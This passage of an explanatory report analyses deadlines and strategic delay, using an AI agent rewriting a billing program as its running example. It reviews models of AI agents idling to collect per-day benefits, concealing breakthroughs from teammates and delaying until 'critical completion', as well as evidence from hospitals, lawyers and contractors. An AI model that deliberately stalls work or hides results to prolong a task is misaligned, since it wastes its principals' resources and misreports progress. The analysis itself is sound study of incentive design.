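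A faster agent can also finish later under the same deadline. If the completion rate doubles to 1 per day at the same daily cost, *s*\* falls to 2.3 days. Under a ten-day deadline, the faster agent idles for 7.7 days and finishes on day 8.5 on average, about half a day later than the slower one, although it finishes more often, in 90 per cent of cases. A company that switches to a faster agent but keeps its old deadlines may therefore wait longer for each finished program.

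### Managers who enjoy running a project

Katolnik and Schöndube ask why most projects overrun their planned time even though timing is among the main goals of project management. They argue that managers delay to prolong the private benefits of running a project, which Schulte and Verbeck describe as the satisfaction of being project leader.

In this model, a strict deadline limits the manager's incentive to put off effort, but it also makes the project less likely to be finished in time. Allowing more time raises the project's expected value but also increases its expected duration and costs, and the best deadline balances these effects.

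So far this resembles the example, but Katolnik and Schöndube also find that the manager always prefers a stricter deadline than the principal does. They explain that the manager's benefits come from the project, so the manager does not want to end it too early. In the example, the agent instead wants as much time as it can get. A two-day deadline is worth 1.6 to it, a 3.2-day deadline 2.0 and a ten-day deadline 3.7, because every day beyond *s*\* gives it another *b* for doing nothing.

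One difference between the models is that effort accumulates in Katolnik and Schöndube's, whereas in the example a day's work that does not finish the program contributes nothing to the next day's. The example shows that benefiting from an open task does not always produce the manager's preference, but it cannot show whether this difference explains the preference.

Katolnik and Schöndube's manager delays for gain and still prefers the tighter deadline, so a request for a tight deadline does not by itself show that an agent is a procrastinator aware of its own weakness. They conclude that both the timing of effort and the agreement on timing threaten completion. A principal who lets such a manager set the deadline may get one that is too short for the principal's purposes.

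*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Boukouras, 2015) also models a worker who receives a private benefit for every period of employment and whose effort determines the probability that the project is completed on time. Its remedy is to hand control to a manager hired on a short-term contract, which can raise the value of the firm.

### When nobody knows whether the project can succeed

An agent may have a reason to wait even if it gains nothing from keeping a task open. *Deadlines in Product Development* (Zhang, 2015) studies projects that may be impossible, which the company and the agent can learn only by trying. Each failed attempt makes both more pessimistic, so the company has to offer a larger reward to keep the agent working. The agent can foresee the larger reward and may prefer to wait for it.

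Zhang's model has two periods, and in each the agent either works or shirks. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the billing program can be rewritten at all, because it depends on an undocumented component. If it can, each period of work has a 75 per cent chance of success. Work costs the agent 1 per period, and the finished program is worth 10 to the company. Neither side noticeably discounts the future. The agent has limited liability, so the company pays it only for success.

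In the first period, work succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent, so a reward of 2.7 is enough to cover the agent's cost. If the agent works and fails, the probability that the job is possible drops from 50 to 20 per cent. The probability of success in the second period is then 15 per cent, so the reward has to be 6.7 to cover the same cost.

Suppose the agent shirks in the first period while the company believes that it worked. The company takes the failure as bad news about the project and offers 6.7. The agent knows that nobody has tried yet, so its chance of success is still 37.5 per cent and its expected gain is 1.5. To make the agent work in the first period, the company must also give it an expected gain of at least 1.5 in that period. Zhang calls the extra payment a dynamic rent.

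If the company commits to ending the project after one period, the agent has no later reward to wait for, and a reward of 2.7 is enough. The company gives up a second attempt worth 0.3 to it but saves the rent of 1.5. Its expected profit rises from about 1.6 to 2.75, while the probability of completion falls from 47 to 37.5 per cent. To save money, Zhang's company ends a project that is still worth continuing.

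The agent does not delay with or without the deadline. Without one, the company pays the agent enough to work in both periods. The deadline replaces this expensive incentive, whereas in the example above it removes idle time. A principal who compared completion dates with and without such a deadline would see no reduction in idle time, even though the principal imposed it because the agent could delay.

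The answer changes if the project looks more promising. With an 80 per cent chance that the job is possible, the second attempt is worth 1.1 and the rent is only 0.6, so the company does better without a deadline. The balance tips at about 71 per cent. Zhang shows more generally that a deadline becomes more attractive when:

- the agent's effort is costly and success is worth little to the company
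- the agent is patient and the company is impatient
- the project looks doubtful from the start.

A very productive agent can also strengthen the case for a deadline. In the example with an 80 per cent chance, suppose the agent's probability of success on a possible job rises from 75 to 90 per cent. A failure then lowers the probability that the job is possible to 29 per cent instead of 50. The rent triples to 1.8 while the second attempt is worth only about 0.4, so the company now prefers the deadline.

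The argument depends on who sets the terms. Zhang contrasts it with a model by Bergemann and Hege, in which an entrepreneur has to ask an investor for each round of funding. If the entrepreneur diverts the money, the investor becomes more pessimistic and demands a larger share. Delay therefore worsens the entrepreneur's later terms, while it improves those of Zhang's agent.

A long-term contract would not help Zhang's company. The late reward has to be high enough to motivate an agent that has tried and failed, and any reward that high also tempts an agent to put off trying. If the company could observe effort, it would not need the deadline. It could also remove the incentive to delay by hiring a different agent for the second period, since the first would then have no late reward to wait for. Replacing people is often costly, while a company can start a new AI agent cheaply, but this works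 only if the first agent places no value on what the second one earns.

Two extensions of the model weaken the case for a deadline. If a failed attempt makes the next one more likely to succeed, the company can offer a smaller reward for late work, and an agent that shirks misses out on the better chance of success. Zhang therefore suggests hard deadlines in the early stages of product development and more lenient ones later. If more projects are waiting, the agent has a reason to finish the current one sooner and accepts a smaller reward for early work.

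Zhang also surveyed 105 people with product development experience. Their average agreement that some products were still worth continuing at the deadline was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Premature deadlines therefore seem to be common, but the survey does not show that companies set them for the reason in the model. A company might equally misjudge how long a product will take, or have a fixed launch date.

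### Milestones

Shortening a single deadline takes time from an agent that has worked but had bad luck as well as from one that has idled. The company can treat them differently if the work produces something verifiable along the way. Kim and Taylor (2025, *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*) and Kim analyse closely related models of this choice. As in Green and Taylor's model, the agent gains by shirking and would shirk indefinitely without a deadline.

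The principal can have the agent do the job directly, which takes one breakthrough, or in two stages, which takes two breakthroughs that each come faster than the single one. Kim and Taylor mention a software company that can build a product on its existing code or first train its team in a new programming language. For the billing program, the agent might rewrite the code directly, or first build a translation tool that the company can test and then use it to rewrite the code.

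Suppose the direct route has a completion rate of 0.5 per day and each stage of the other route a rate of 1 per day. Both take two days on average. If *T* is the deadline and Δ the extension that the company grants when the first stage is complete, the probabilities of completion for an agent that always works are

direct: 1 − e^(−0.5*T*)

two stages: 1 − (1 + *T*e^(−Δ))e^(−*T*)

| Deadline | Direct | Two stages, no extension | Two stages, one extra day after the first |
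|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | 26% | 50% |
| 2 days | 63% | 59% | 77% |
| 3 days | 78% | 80% | 90% |

With a short deadline and no extension, the direct route is better, because one breakthrough in a day is more likely than two. Kim and Taylor call this the deadline effect. A stricter deadline can therefore change the agent's method as well as its effort, favouring a method that produces nothing the company can check until the end.

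The extension works in the opposite direction, and Kim and Taylor call its contribution the milestone effect. Part of the improvement in the last column comes from the extra time. An agent on the direct route with two full days would finish in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for one day plus a possible extra day. The advantage of the milestone is that the extra day goes only to an agent that has demonstrably worked, whereas in the earlier example a day added to a deadline already longer than *s*\* becomes one more idle day.

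Kim and Taylor first work out how long the extension must be for a planner who does the work without an agent and faces fixed deadlines. When the program is worth 362 and the project costs 10 per day to run, the two-stage route is best throughout if reaching the milestone extends the deadline by at least 0.72 days, or about 17 hours. With a shorter extension, the planner should start with the two-stage route and switch to the direct one if the first stage is still incomplete when the deadline is near.

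When the principal cannot observe the agent's effort, the principal chooses the deadline and the extension as well as the route. If both routes are equally fast on average, the best contract depends on the project's value relative to its running cost. A low-return project gets the direct route with a short deadline, and a high-return project gets the two-stage route. A project with a return in between starts on the two-stage route and switches to the direct route if the agent does not reach the milestone in time.

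Splitting the work into two stages may also slow it down. Kim finds that a small loss of speed leaves the pattern unchanged. With a large loss, the direct route is best for most projects, but for a very valuable project it can be best to switch routes twice. The agent starts on the direct route because it is faster, moves to the two-stage route so that the principal can check its progress, and returns to the direct route as the deadline approaches.

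All of this requires a milestone that the company can verify. A translation tool that passes a test written by the company would probably qualify, but the agent's statement that the design is done would not. If only the agent can tell whether it has finished the first stage, the company needs something like Green and Taylor's soft deadline with probation.

### Deadlines in teams

When a company gives the same task to several agents at once, even an agent with no continuation benefit can gain from delay, because another agent may do the work while it waits. Külpmann finds both this free-riding and procrastination in teams that face a deadline.

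*Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) adds the possibility that a team member conceals success. Two partners share a project, and each can work to produce breakthroughs, but neither can see the other's effort or breakthroughs. Later breakthroughs add less value than the first. Either partner can end the work and put the result to use at any time, and both lose something each day until then. The partners might be two researchers trying to solve the same problem, or two AI agents trying to make the billing program faster.

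When the deadline is close, each partner works as hard as possible because the other has little time left to succeed. A partner who succeeds says nothing, because knowing this would give the other less reason to keep working. The project then runs until the deadline even if both partners have already succeeded.

This pattern does not hold when the deadline is far away. A partner without a breakthrough expects the other to produce one, and so puts in little effort. A partner who does succeed is unwilling to wait so long and ends the project at once. In the early part of a long project, partners therefore put in little effort and end the project as soon as one of them succeeds. Later, they work hard and do not disclose a breakthrough until the deadline.

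A tighter deadline can therefore lengthen the expected time to completion. Suppose the silent period covers the last four days. With a four-day deadline, the project always ends on the fourth day. With a six-day deadline, a success in the first two days ends the project immediately. If the partners' low effort produces successes at a combined rate of 0.5 per day during those two days, the project ends after 2.7 days on average, even though it sometimes takes all six. If the combined rate were below 0.25 per day, the longer deadline would increase the average time instead.

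Finishing earlier may have a drawback, because the partners can expect fewer breakthroughs when one of them stops the project after the first. Campbell and colleagues find that a single finite deadline is best for the partners overall, and that at this deadline they are better off when each can conceal success than when successes are public. Secrecy causes delay but also strengthens the incentive to work, and the second effect is larger. If the deadline is too short, the partners may do better to make successes public. These results concern the partners' own welfare, and a company that cared mainly about an early result could prefer a different deadline and different disclosure rules.

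Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, also models team members who may put off work to exploit the later efforts of others, but finds that a deadline does not benefit the team if its members can adjust their effort frequently and design their contracts optimally. The contracts must be able to treat members differently, so giving every member the same share may leave a problem that a better division of rewards would solve. If a company with several agents can identify and reward each agent's contribution, changing the rewards may be better than shortening the deadline.

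*It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) is the most direct application to AI. It defines a labour game in which a group of agents must complete a number of units of work within a fixed number of steps. In each step, an agent either does one unit, which lowers its payoff, or idles. If the work is incomplete at the end, every agent receives a larger penalty. The agents can communicate only through the work itself.

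Suppose a task takes three units of work within ten steps, each unit lowers the payoff of the agent that does it by 1, and failure lowers each agent's payoff by 5. An agent would do up to five units to avoid failure, so it is willing to do all three alone. Schiavone and colleagues prove that an agent that knows nothing about the others' incentives will idle for seven steps and work in the last three. If another agent does one unit in the meantime, the first agent waits one step longer. The final unit always falls on the final step, which they call critical completion.

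The agent waits only because someone else might do some of the work. If it knew it was alone, it would have no preference about when to work, since each unit takes the same effort at any step and finishing early brings no reward. A stricter deadline works very well against this kind of delay. With six steps instead of ten, the agent completes the task four steps earlier. With three steps, it works from the start. With two, it cannot complete the task alone, and it idles unless it can count on help.

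The sharp limit comes from the assumption that each unit of work succeeds. If a unit could fail, an agent that left itself exactly three steps for three units would often miss the deadline. The company would then have to choose between allowing some idle time and accepting a lower probability of completion, as in the example with a completion rate.

The theorem also depends on how much work an agent is willing to do. If the task takes six units of work and failing is only as bad for an agent as doing five, no agent will finish it alone. Schiavone and colleagues find that tasks needing several agents often remain incomplete, and a stricter deadline would not make any single agent willing to do more. They illustrate the theory with agents trained by reinforcement learning. This shows what follows from these rewards, but it doesn't show that language-model agents in commercial use have them.

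Rewarding agents for each unit of work, rather than for each time step, gives them the same incentive to prolong the task. Schiavone and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that cleaning robots rewarded for labour are inefficient and often fail to finish the job.

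## Deadlines the agent does not believe

In the deadline example, the company ends the task on a fixed date, and the agent believes that it will. Suppose the deadline is 3.2 days and the agent has worked from the start but has not finished the billing program in time, which happens in one case in five. Stopping would not recover the money already spent, so the company should compare only future costs and gains. If the agent works throughout a 3.2-day extension, it finishes in 80 per cent of cases, and the task stays open for an average of 1.6 more days. The extension is therefore profitable if the program's value, minus the payment to the agent, exceeds two days' running costs.

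The program had to pass the same test on the first day. If the completion rate never changes, a company that was right to start is also right to extend at every deadline. Partial progress makes extending more tempting, as with the program that passes 98 per cent of its tests. A company can also be tempted to extend after bad news. In the earlier example based on Zhang's model, a second attempt is still worth about 0.5 to the company after the first has failed.

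### What the agent expects after the deadline

Let *R* be what the agent expects to gain after the deadline if it has not finished by then. In the earlier calculation, the agent's continuation value fell to zero at the deadline. Now it falls only to *R*, and the agent starts work when the number of days left is

(1/λ) ln(1 + λ(*k* − *R*)/*b*)

As before, *k* is the agent's net gain from seeing the task through. With the same numbers (λ = 0.5, *k* = 2 and *b* = 0.25), and a deadline long enough to leave room for the work, the results are:

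| Expected gain after the deadline (*R*) | Days of work before the deadline | Probability of completion by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 75% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0% |

A certain and final extension of one day is worth about 1 to this agent. The agent treats the later date as the real deadline, so it works for 2.2 days before the original deadline and, if necessary, for the extra day, up to 3.2 days in total. The company therefore loses a day, but the eventual probability of completion stays at 80 per cent.

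A long extension can do more damage even if the agent thinks it unlikely. Ten more days would be worth 3.7 to the agent, so a 27 per cent chance of getting them raises *R* to 1. If the chance is above 54 per cent, the agent does nothing before the original deadline. If it expects every deadline to be replaced by another, it in effect has no deadline and never starts. Even stopping the agent may leave *R* above zero if the company can restart it later.

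However, an extension helps the company only if the agent works during it. If the agent takes one extension as a sign that more will follow, it will idle, so a company that foresees this has a reason to keep to its deadline. That reason is as fragile as the expectation that can support Mason and Välimäki's falling payments, because once the deadline has passed, both sides would gain by agreeing that one more extension will be the last.

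### A binding deadline or discretion to stop

The company may also want to stop because it doubts that the agent can do the job. In *A Tenure-Clock Problem* (2015), later published as *Dynamic performance evaluation with deadlines* (2018), Chen and Ishida compare a principal who commits to a deadline with one who can stop at any moment. The agent knows whether it can succeed, but the principal does not. The principal pays a fixed amount per day and a bonus for success. It can enforce a low level of effort but cannot observe any effort beyond that.

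An able agent works hard only near the expected end of the task. If nobody discounts the future and low effort never succeeds, Chen and Ishida's formula for this final stretch is the same as the one for *s*\* in the deadline example.

A principal that can choose when to stop does so once repeated failures suggest that the agent can't do the task. But failure is weak evidence of inability when the agent has hardly tried, so the principal is reluctant to stop. That reluctance gives the agent less reason to work, and as long as the agent makes little effort, further failures give the principal little new reason to stop.

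Chen and Ishida prove that a binding deadline helps only if the principal is optimistic enough at the start. Suppose each day the program stays open costs the company a tenth of the program's value, the completion rate is 0.5 per day, and low effort almost never succeeds. Continuing is then worthwhile as long as the company believes the agent has more than a 20 per cent chance of being able.

If the company's estimate starts at 50 per cent, 2.8 days of failed work would lower it to 20 per cent. Because 2.8 days is less than 3.2 days, an able agent works from the start, and a binding deadline would change nothing. The program gets finished in about 38 per cent of cases.

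If the company's estimate starts at 60 per cent, it would take 3.6 days of failed work to bring it down to 20 per cent. An able agent would prefer to idle until 3.2 days of work were left. But while it idles, the company's estimate barely moves, so that point hardly gets closer and the company pays for almost no work. In equilibrium, the company stops much earlier, when its estimate has fallen to about 56 per cent. The agent foresees this and works at once, but it has only about nine hours, so the probability of completion is 10 per cent, compared with 48 per cent under a binding deadline of 3.2 days.

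A principal that cannot commit to a deadline can therefore end a project too early or too late, and may give up sooner on an agent it rates more highly. It tends to stop too late when low effort succeeds often enough to make waiting attractive.

According to Chen and Ishida, a binding deadline is more likely to pay when:

- success is worth a lot to the principal
- the principal has good reason to think the agent able
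- outside events seldom cut the work short
- able agents succeed quickly even at low effort.

They argue that these conditions fit universities and law firms, where junior staff must often earn promotion by a set date or leave. This is an interpretation of those professions rather than a test of the model.

Discretion has an advantage when visible news may arrive. Suppose a supplier might withdraw, at a rate of 0.1 per day, a component that the program cannot be completed without. In Chen and Ishida's extension for such events, a principal bound by a deadline keeps paying until that date, while a principal with discretion stops at once. Under discretion, the agent risks losing both its daily benefit and its chance to finish, so it starts sooner. With the numbers from the deadline example, it starts 5.4 days before the expected end under discretion and 4.0 days before it under a binding deadline.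 A company could combine the advantages of discretion and a binding deadline by committing to a deadline that moves earlier if the supplier withdraws the component, provided both sides can verify the withdrawal.

### Stopping when the agent looks unable

The company could promise to stop once the agent's assessed ability falls to a certain level, instead of naming a date. Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Career Patterns and Career Concerns*, call this a finishing line and find that a deadline is always better. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a worker is able, and a single breakthrough would prove that they are. Employers can observe the worker's effort and pay a wage that reflects the output they expect. A worker who is dismissed without a breakthrough suffers a penalty.

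Under a finishing line, the worker is dismissed once their assessed ability falls far enough, and hard work without success makes it fall faster. The worker has little reason to hurry while the assessment and the wage are high, but works hard to get the job over with when both are low. Effort therefore peaks when success is least likely. Bonatti and Hörner conclude that the best finishing line ends the work immediately, because the work costs more than it brings in.

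The result on finishing lines comes from a preliminary draft and depends on a wage that follows assessed ability, but a finishing line works no better for an agent with a constant benefit *b*. If success requires effort, an agent that never tries produces no evidence against itself and can collect *b* indefinitely. A deadline avoids this because the date arrives whether or not the agent tries.

The finishing-line result assumes that employers observe effort. Bonatti and Hörner (2017) find that when effort is hidden, some workers would be better off facing a penalty for missing the deadline, because it helps them commit themselves. An agent may therefore accept such a penalty without being confident of finishing early.

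### Accepting the first adequate result

A principal may also be tempted to continue after the agent has succeeded. For example, the company may ask for a better version of the billing program before it will pay, even though the program passes every test. *Delegating Innovation Projects with Deadline* (Rahmani and Ramachandran, 2021) studies this choice for clients who commission designs or technical solutions over a fixed number of rounds. It compares two policies with the same deadline: committed stopping, where the client accepts and pays for the first usable solution, and flexible stopping, where the client may ask for another.

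Flexible stopping gives the provider less reason to work hard early, because a usable solution may bring more work instead of payment. In one of the paper's illustrations, high effort costs the provider 2 and produces a usable solution 80 per cent of the time, while low effort costs 0.4 and does so 25 per cent of the time. Evaluating a solution costs the client 0.5. Under the paper's formulas, inducing high effort from the first round in a highly capable provider (12 on the paper's scale) takes a payment of about 4.5 with committed stopping and 6.2 with flexible stopping.

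Flexible stopping is still often the better policy. When Rahmani and Ramachandran drew 10,000 sets of values at random and let the client choose the best payment under each policy, flexible stopping was better in 62 per cent of cases and committed stopping in 18 per cent, with ties in the rest. These percentages depend on the ranges from which they drew the values, so they do not show how often real clients should commit. Committed stopping does best when the provider is highly capable and the cost of evaluation is moderate. If the provider cannot vary its effort, or the project has no deadline, flexible stopping is always at least as good.

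### Giving someone else the decision

A principal who cannot keep to a deadline can hand the decision to someone who will enforce it. Boukouras models a worker who benefits from staying employed. Suppose high effort raises the chance of finishing on time from 40 to 80 per cent. A project finished on time brings in 50 in each of two periods, while a late one brings in 30 in the second period only. The owner can instead close a late project and receive 5 immediately. If the worker believes the owner will close a late project, a wage of 5, which the worker loses on closure, is enough to induce high effort. The owner then expects 77, compared with 58 without incentives.

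But once the project is late, the owner earns 25 after the wage by continuing it and only 5 by closing it, so the worker can foresee that the owner will continue. If the owner tied the worker's pay to profits instead, the owner would have to pay a higher average wage, because the worker dislikes risk.

Boukouras solves this with a manager who is paid a share of first-period profits. For this manager, continuing a late project means a first-period loss of 5 on the wage, while closing it means a gain of 5. The manager therefore closes late projects and continues those on time, and the worker makes the effort. The company with the billing program could similarly give control of the computing budget to a department judged only on this quarter's results.

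Boukouras assumes that such a manager could divert some of the profits, so the owner has to offer an equally attractive share. This share costs more when profits are volatile, because the manager gains from good results but does not pay for losses. When a project is late, the owner would also gain 20 by continuing, and could offer the manager part of that to keep the project open. Boukouras notes that the simple contract fails if they can renegotiate this way. A separate budget department therefore makes a deadline credible only if the people who want the program cannot overrule or bargain with that department.

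### Protecting the agent from early cancellation

A principal's commitment can also protect the agent. In *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026), the principal may find something better to do after the agent has put in effort but before the result is known. An agent that expects to lose its reward this way has less reason to work. The principal can promise to complete the project, or reserve the right to cancel it, either for a fee or for free.

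When the principal allows cancellation, it sets a higher cancellation fee for projects of low value. It already has enough reason to continue a valuable project, but the fee is needed to make continuing a less valuable one credible. Bozzoli and Pommey find that principals who can cancel for free always cancel more projects than is best for society.

The risk of cancellation therefore reduces effort in Bozzoli and Pommey's model but increases it in Chen and Ishida's. Chen and Ishida's agent earns its bonus as soon as it succeeds, so by working sooner it can collect the bonus before the project is cancelled. Bozzoli and Pommey's agent has to work first and then wait to see whether the project survives. An AI agent that gains from each finished part of a program is closer to Chen and Ishida's agent, and one that gains only if the company eventually uses the program is closer to Bozzoli and Pommey's.

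### When flexibility is worth its cost

A company that always enforces its deadline will sometimes throw away useful work. In the deadline example, an agent given 3.2 days works the whole time, so it misses the deadline only through bad luck. The threat to abandon an unfinished program prevents the idling that a longer schedule would allow, but carrying out the threat punishes an agent that did not idle.

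The loss is greater if some agents gain nothing from an open task and would work under any deadline. Suppose the company cannot tell these honest agents from strategic ones and considers one final extension of 3.2 days, which all of them expect. The extension raises an honest agent's probability of finishing from 80 to 96 per cent. A strategic agent idles for the first 3.2 days, so its probability of finishing stays at 80 per cent. The table shows the share of honest agents above which the extension is worth granting.

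| Cost of each open day, as a share of the program's value after the agent's payment | Honest agents needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 72% |

The benefits of flexibility therefore outweigh its drawbacks when delay does little harm or when most agents would work anyway. A company that knows little about its agents has a stronger case for a hard deadline if each day of delay does a lot of harm.

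The company can improve on both policies if it can base the extension on evidence that an idle agent could not produce. Kim and Taylor's milestones provide such evidence, and Madsen's best deadline depends on the project's output. When only the agent can see a setback, Feng and colleagues' random extensions limit what it can gain by reporting one. For the billing program, the company could promise in advance to extend only if the agent had a working version of the database by the third day. A long activity log would be weaker evidence, because an agent that wanted more time could produce one without making progress on the program.

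## Evidence from people paid for time or held to deadlines

Finishing times alone seldom reveal strategic delay, so researchers who study people have either looked for payment rules that change sharply on a known day or set the rules themselves in a laboratory.

### Hospitals that wait for a payment

Some American patients who are too ill to go home from an ordinary hospital move to a long-term-care hospital, typically for three or four weeks. *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) studies how Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans, pays for these stays. From 2007 to 2012, Medicare paid about $1,380 a day up to a threshold, which depended on the diagnosis and fell on about day 23 on average. It added about $13,625 on the threshold day and paid nothing for later days.

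The data cover all 587,000 Medicare stays from that period. About 2 per cent of all stays ended on each day just before the threshold, and 9 per cent ended on the threshold day. There was no such spike between 2000 and 2002, when Medicare paid about $1,071 for every day. The later rule violates Schulte and Verbeck's truth-telling constraint because the hospital earns far more by discharging a patient on the threshold day than a day earlier.

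Medicare recalculates the thresholds each year, and for most diagnoses the threshold moved at least once, usually by a day. When it moved a day later, the average stay grew by 0.3 days. This is good evidence that the payment explains the timing, because the patients compared have the same diagnosis.

A delay is also strategic only if the hospital could have discharged the patient sooner without loss of quality. Most of the extra patients who left at the threshold went home or to a less intensive facility, and Einav and colleagues found no sign that the timing affected deaths. About 31 per cent of patients died within 90 days of admission. With 95 per cent confidence, the estimates rule out that an extra day in hospital lowers this rate by more than about 4 per cent or raises it by more than about 2 per cent, in relative terms. They do not rule out harm or benefit short of death, or effects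 on particular kinds of patient.

The hospitals also planned ahead. Discharges were already low well before the threshold. If hospitals had looked only one day forward, discharges would have dropped sharply on the last day before it, when waiting one more day was worth over $13,000. The earlier drop makes sense if the chance of losing a patient early, for example through death or relapse, is only about 2 per cent per day, because ten days before the threshold a hospital then still has an 82 per cent chance of collecting the payment. Like the agent in Mason and Välimäki's model, the hospital weighs ending the stay today against everything it can expect from continuing.

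Yet the average stay was slightly shorter under the new rule, at 25.3 days compared with 26.6. Once a patient had passed the threshold, each further day added costs but no revenue for the hospital, so discharges stayed high for about another week. The patients also differed between the two periods, so the averages alone are weak evidence of the rule's effect.

Under the older system, Medicare set the daily rate to match a hospital's estimated daily cost, so an extra day brought little profit. That makes it a weak test of how hospitals respond to a daily benefit. The study shows that hospitals will wait for a lump sum, but it doesn't show that they extend a stay for a small gain each day.

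Admitting patients to long-term care hospitals at all may waste more money than the threshold does. *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2023) examined what happened when such a hospital opened in a new area. Most of its patients would otherwise have gone to a nursing facility that offered similar care for much less money, and they did no better in the hospital on any measured outcome.

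### Lawyers paid by the hour

American lawyers in injury cases usually take a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client wins. Those who charge by the hour instead have a continuation benefit if their hourly rate exceeds what they could earn on other work. *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* (Helland, 2003) compares American states in 1992 and examines malpractice claims in Florida around the time of a law that capped contingency fees. It concludes that hourly fees lengthen the time to settlement.

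Alexander Tabarrok, its co-author, explained the reasoning in a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Give the Lawyer his Cut* (2005). Lawyers who cannot take a large share of the winnings turn to alternatives such as hourly billing, which gives them little reason to turn away weak cases. Critics doubted that caps on contingency fees push lawyers towards hourly billing. Tabarrok replied in another post, *More on Contingent Fees* (2005), that the main results were empirical: where the law restricts contingency fees, lawyers drop more cases and settlements take longer.

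That reply supports the finding but not the explanation for it. A cap also reduces the lawyer's payment for completing a case, and in Mason and Välimäki's model a lower payment slows the work even if the agent gains nothing from an open case. Longer settlement times after a cap could therefore come from a larger *b*, a smaller *w* or a different mix of cases.

*The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements* (Helland and Klick, 2006) comes closer to measuring the effect of hourly pay itself. It uses 407 class actions, in which one lawyer represents many victims who have little reason to watch the lawyer closely. Depending on the case, the judge sets the lawyer's fee as a percentage of the settlement or multiplies the hours worked by a local hourly rate, which American courts call the lodestar method.

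A lawyer who expects hourly pay should negotiate for as long as possible and settle just before the trial, because losing at trial means losing the fee. Let *S* be the fees earned so far, *L* the extra fees from a trial and *p* the chance of winning. Going to trial is worthwhile only if *p*(*S* + *L*) is greater than *S*. With an even chance of winning, *L* would have to exceed *S*, which is unlikely because negotiations in these cases lasted 896 days on average and the 17 trials averaged 9.5 days. The trial date works much like a hard deadline on the lawyer's hourly income.

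The estimates match the prediction. If a court always used percentages, each month closer to the trial would lower the settlement rate by about 8 per cent. If it always used hourly pay, each month closer would raise the rate by about 7 per cent. The rate rises as the trial approaches only where judges use hourly pay in more than about 56 per cent of cases, and only one of the 11 court offices was above that level, at 59 per cent.

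The evidence has other weaknesses:

- The main estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level.
- Only about 17 per cent of the sample had a trial date. For the rest, the estimates show no clear link between hourly pay and the speed of settlement.
- Helland and Klick inferred what each lawyer expected from the practice of the local court, and the four federal districts were not a random sample.

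The findings suggest that hourly pay moves settlements closer to the trial date, but they don't reliably measure the total delay. As a remedy, Helland and Klick point to a proposal by Klement and Neeman in which the hourly rate falls as the case goes on. Mason and Välimäki's falling payment works on the same principle.

### Penalties for late roads

A highway contractor who misses the deadline must still finish the road and pays a penalty for each day it is late. Lorko and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lewis and Bajari, which found that California highway contractors finished sooner when the contract rewarded speed, with no loss of quality. The value to commuters was well above the extra pay, although that comparison depends on the model's assumptions.

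Records from Minnesota are more detailed and give the contractors' work plans, hours and delays day by day. When something unexpected sped up or slowed down the work, contractors changed their effort during the job, as a model of deadlines and penalties predicts.

An invented example shows why. Suppose bad weather puts a job five days behind, and making up *n* days costs the contractor 500*n*² dollars in overtime, so the *n*th day costs about 1,000*n* dollars. If the penalty is $3,000 per late day, the contractor makes up three days and finishes two days late. If it is $5,000, the contractor makes up all five. Suppose also that each late day costs commuters $10,000.

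| Penalty per day | Days late | Overtime | Penalties paid | Cost to commuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 2 | $4,500 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 | 0 | $12,500 | $0 | $0 |

The higher penalty makes bad weather $2,000 more expensive for the contractor and saves commuters $20,000. If the job had been on schedule, neither penalty would have given the contractor a reason to finish early.

In Minnesota, too, the estimated gains are much larger than the added risk. In simulations based on the records, a more efficient choice of contract terms raises welfare, including the value of commuters' time, by 22.5 per cent of the contract's value. The standard deviation of the contractors' costs, a measure of their risk, rises by less than 1 per cent of that value. Much of the gain comes from reducing the traffic delays that roadworks cause, so a company waiting for a billing program could not expect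 the same return unless each day of delay was similarly costly.

The Minnesota contractors varied their effort because faster work costs more, which is the kind of moral hazard in Mason and Välimäki's model. They did not need to gain anything from the road closure itself. Because late roads still get finished, the records cannot show how many projects a hard deadline would have left incomplete.

### Waiting to match an estimate

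In the experiment by Lorko and colleagues, the 116 people described earlier gave higher estimates and took longer when they were paid only for accuracy. The experiment also had two control groups of 41 people each. One group was paid a flat 20 Australian dollars, and the other was paid 10 dollars plus a reward for speed. The table gives the averages for the third and last round, after everyone had practised.

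| Pay | Estimate | Time taken | Checks of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 329 seconds | 343 seconds | 5 |
| Accuracy and speed | 318 seconds | 312 seconds | 2 |
| Speed only | 277 seconds | 286 seconds | 0 |
| Flat fee | 373 seconds | 319 seconds | 0 |

The people paid a flat fee gave the highest estimates, so a high estimate is not by itself a sign of strategic padding. They had no reason to estimate carefully and spent less time doing so than any other group. But they then finished almost a minute ahead of their estimates, which shows that people do not automatically slow down to fill the time they have allowed.

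Across all rounds and groups, paying people for accuracy added about 25 seconds to the task, 22 of them on the last table. Paying them for speed cut about 30 seconds.

Adding pay for speed reduced the waiting but did not end it, because finishing early still cost participants more in accuracy pay than it earned them in speed pay. Speed pay was 3,000 dollars divided by the number of seconds taken. At 300 seconds, one more second cost a participant about 3 cents in speed pay, while each second short of the estimate cost 10 cents in accuracy pay, so someone ahead of their estimate gained nearly 7 cents by waiting another second. Speed pay had its effect mainly at the start, when it made a low estimate more attractive. A company that pays a bonus for speed and a larger one for hitting the schedule may get tighter schedules but still not get the work as soon as it is ready.

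Only some participants exploited the rules. One who expected to need about six minutes allowed eight minutes in the rounds where speed earned nothing. Others saw the opportunity but made little use of it, which Lorko and colleagues suggest was because they felt it would be dishonest. The models leave out this reluctance, so they may overstate how much people delay when the stakes are small.

### Deadlines as a cure for procrastination

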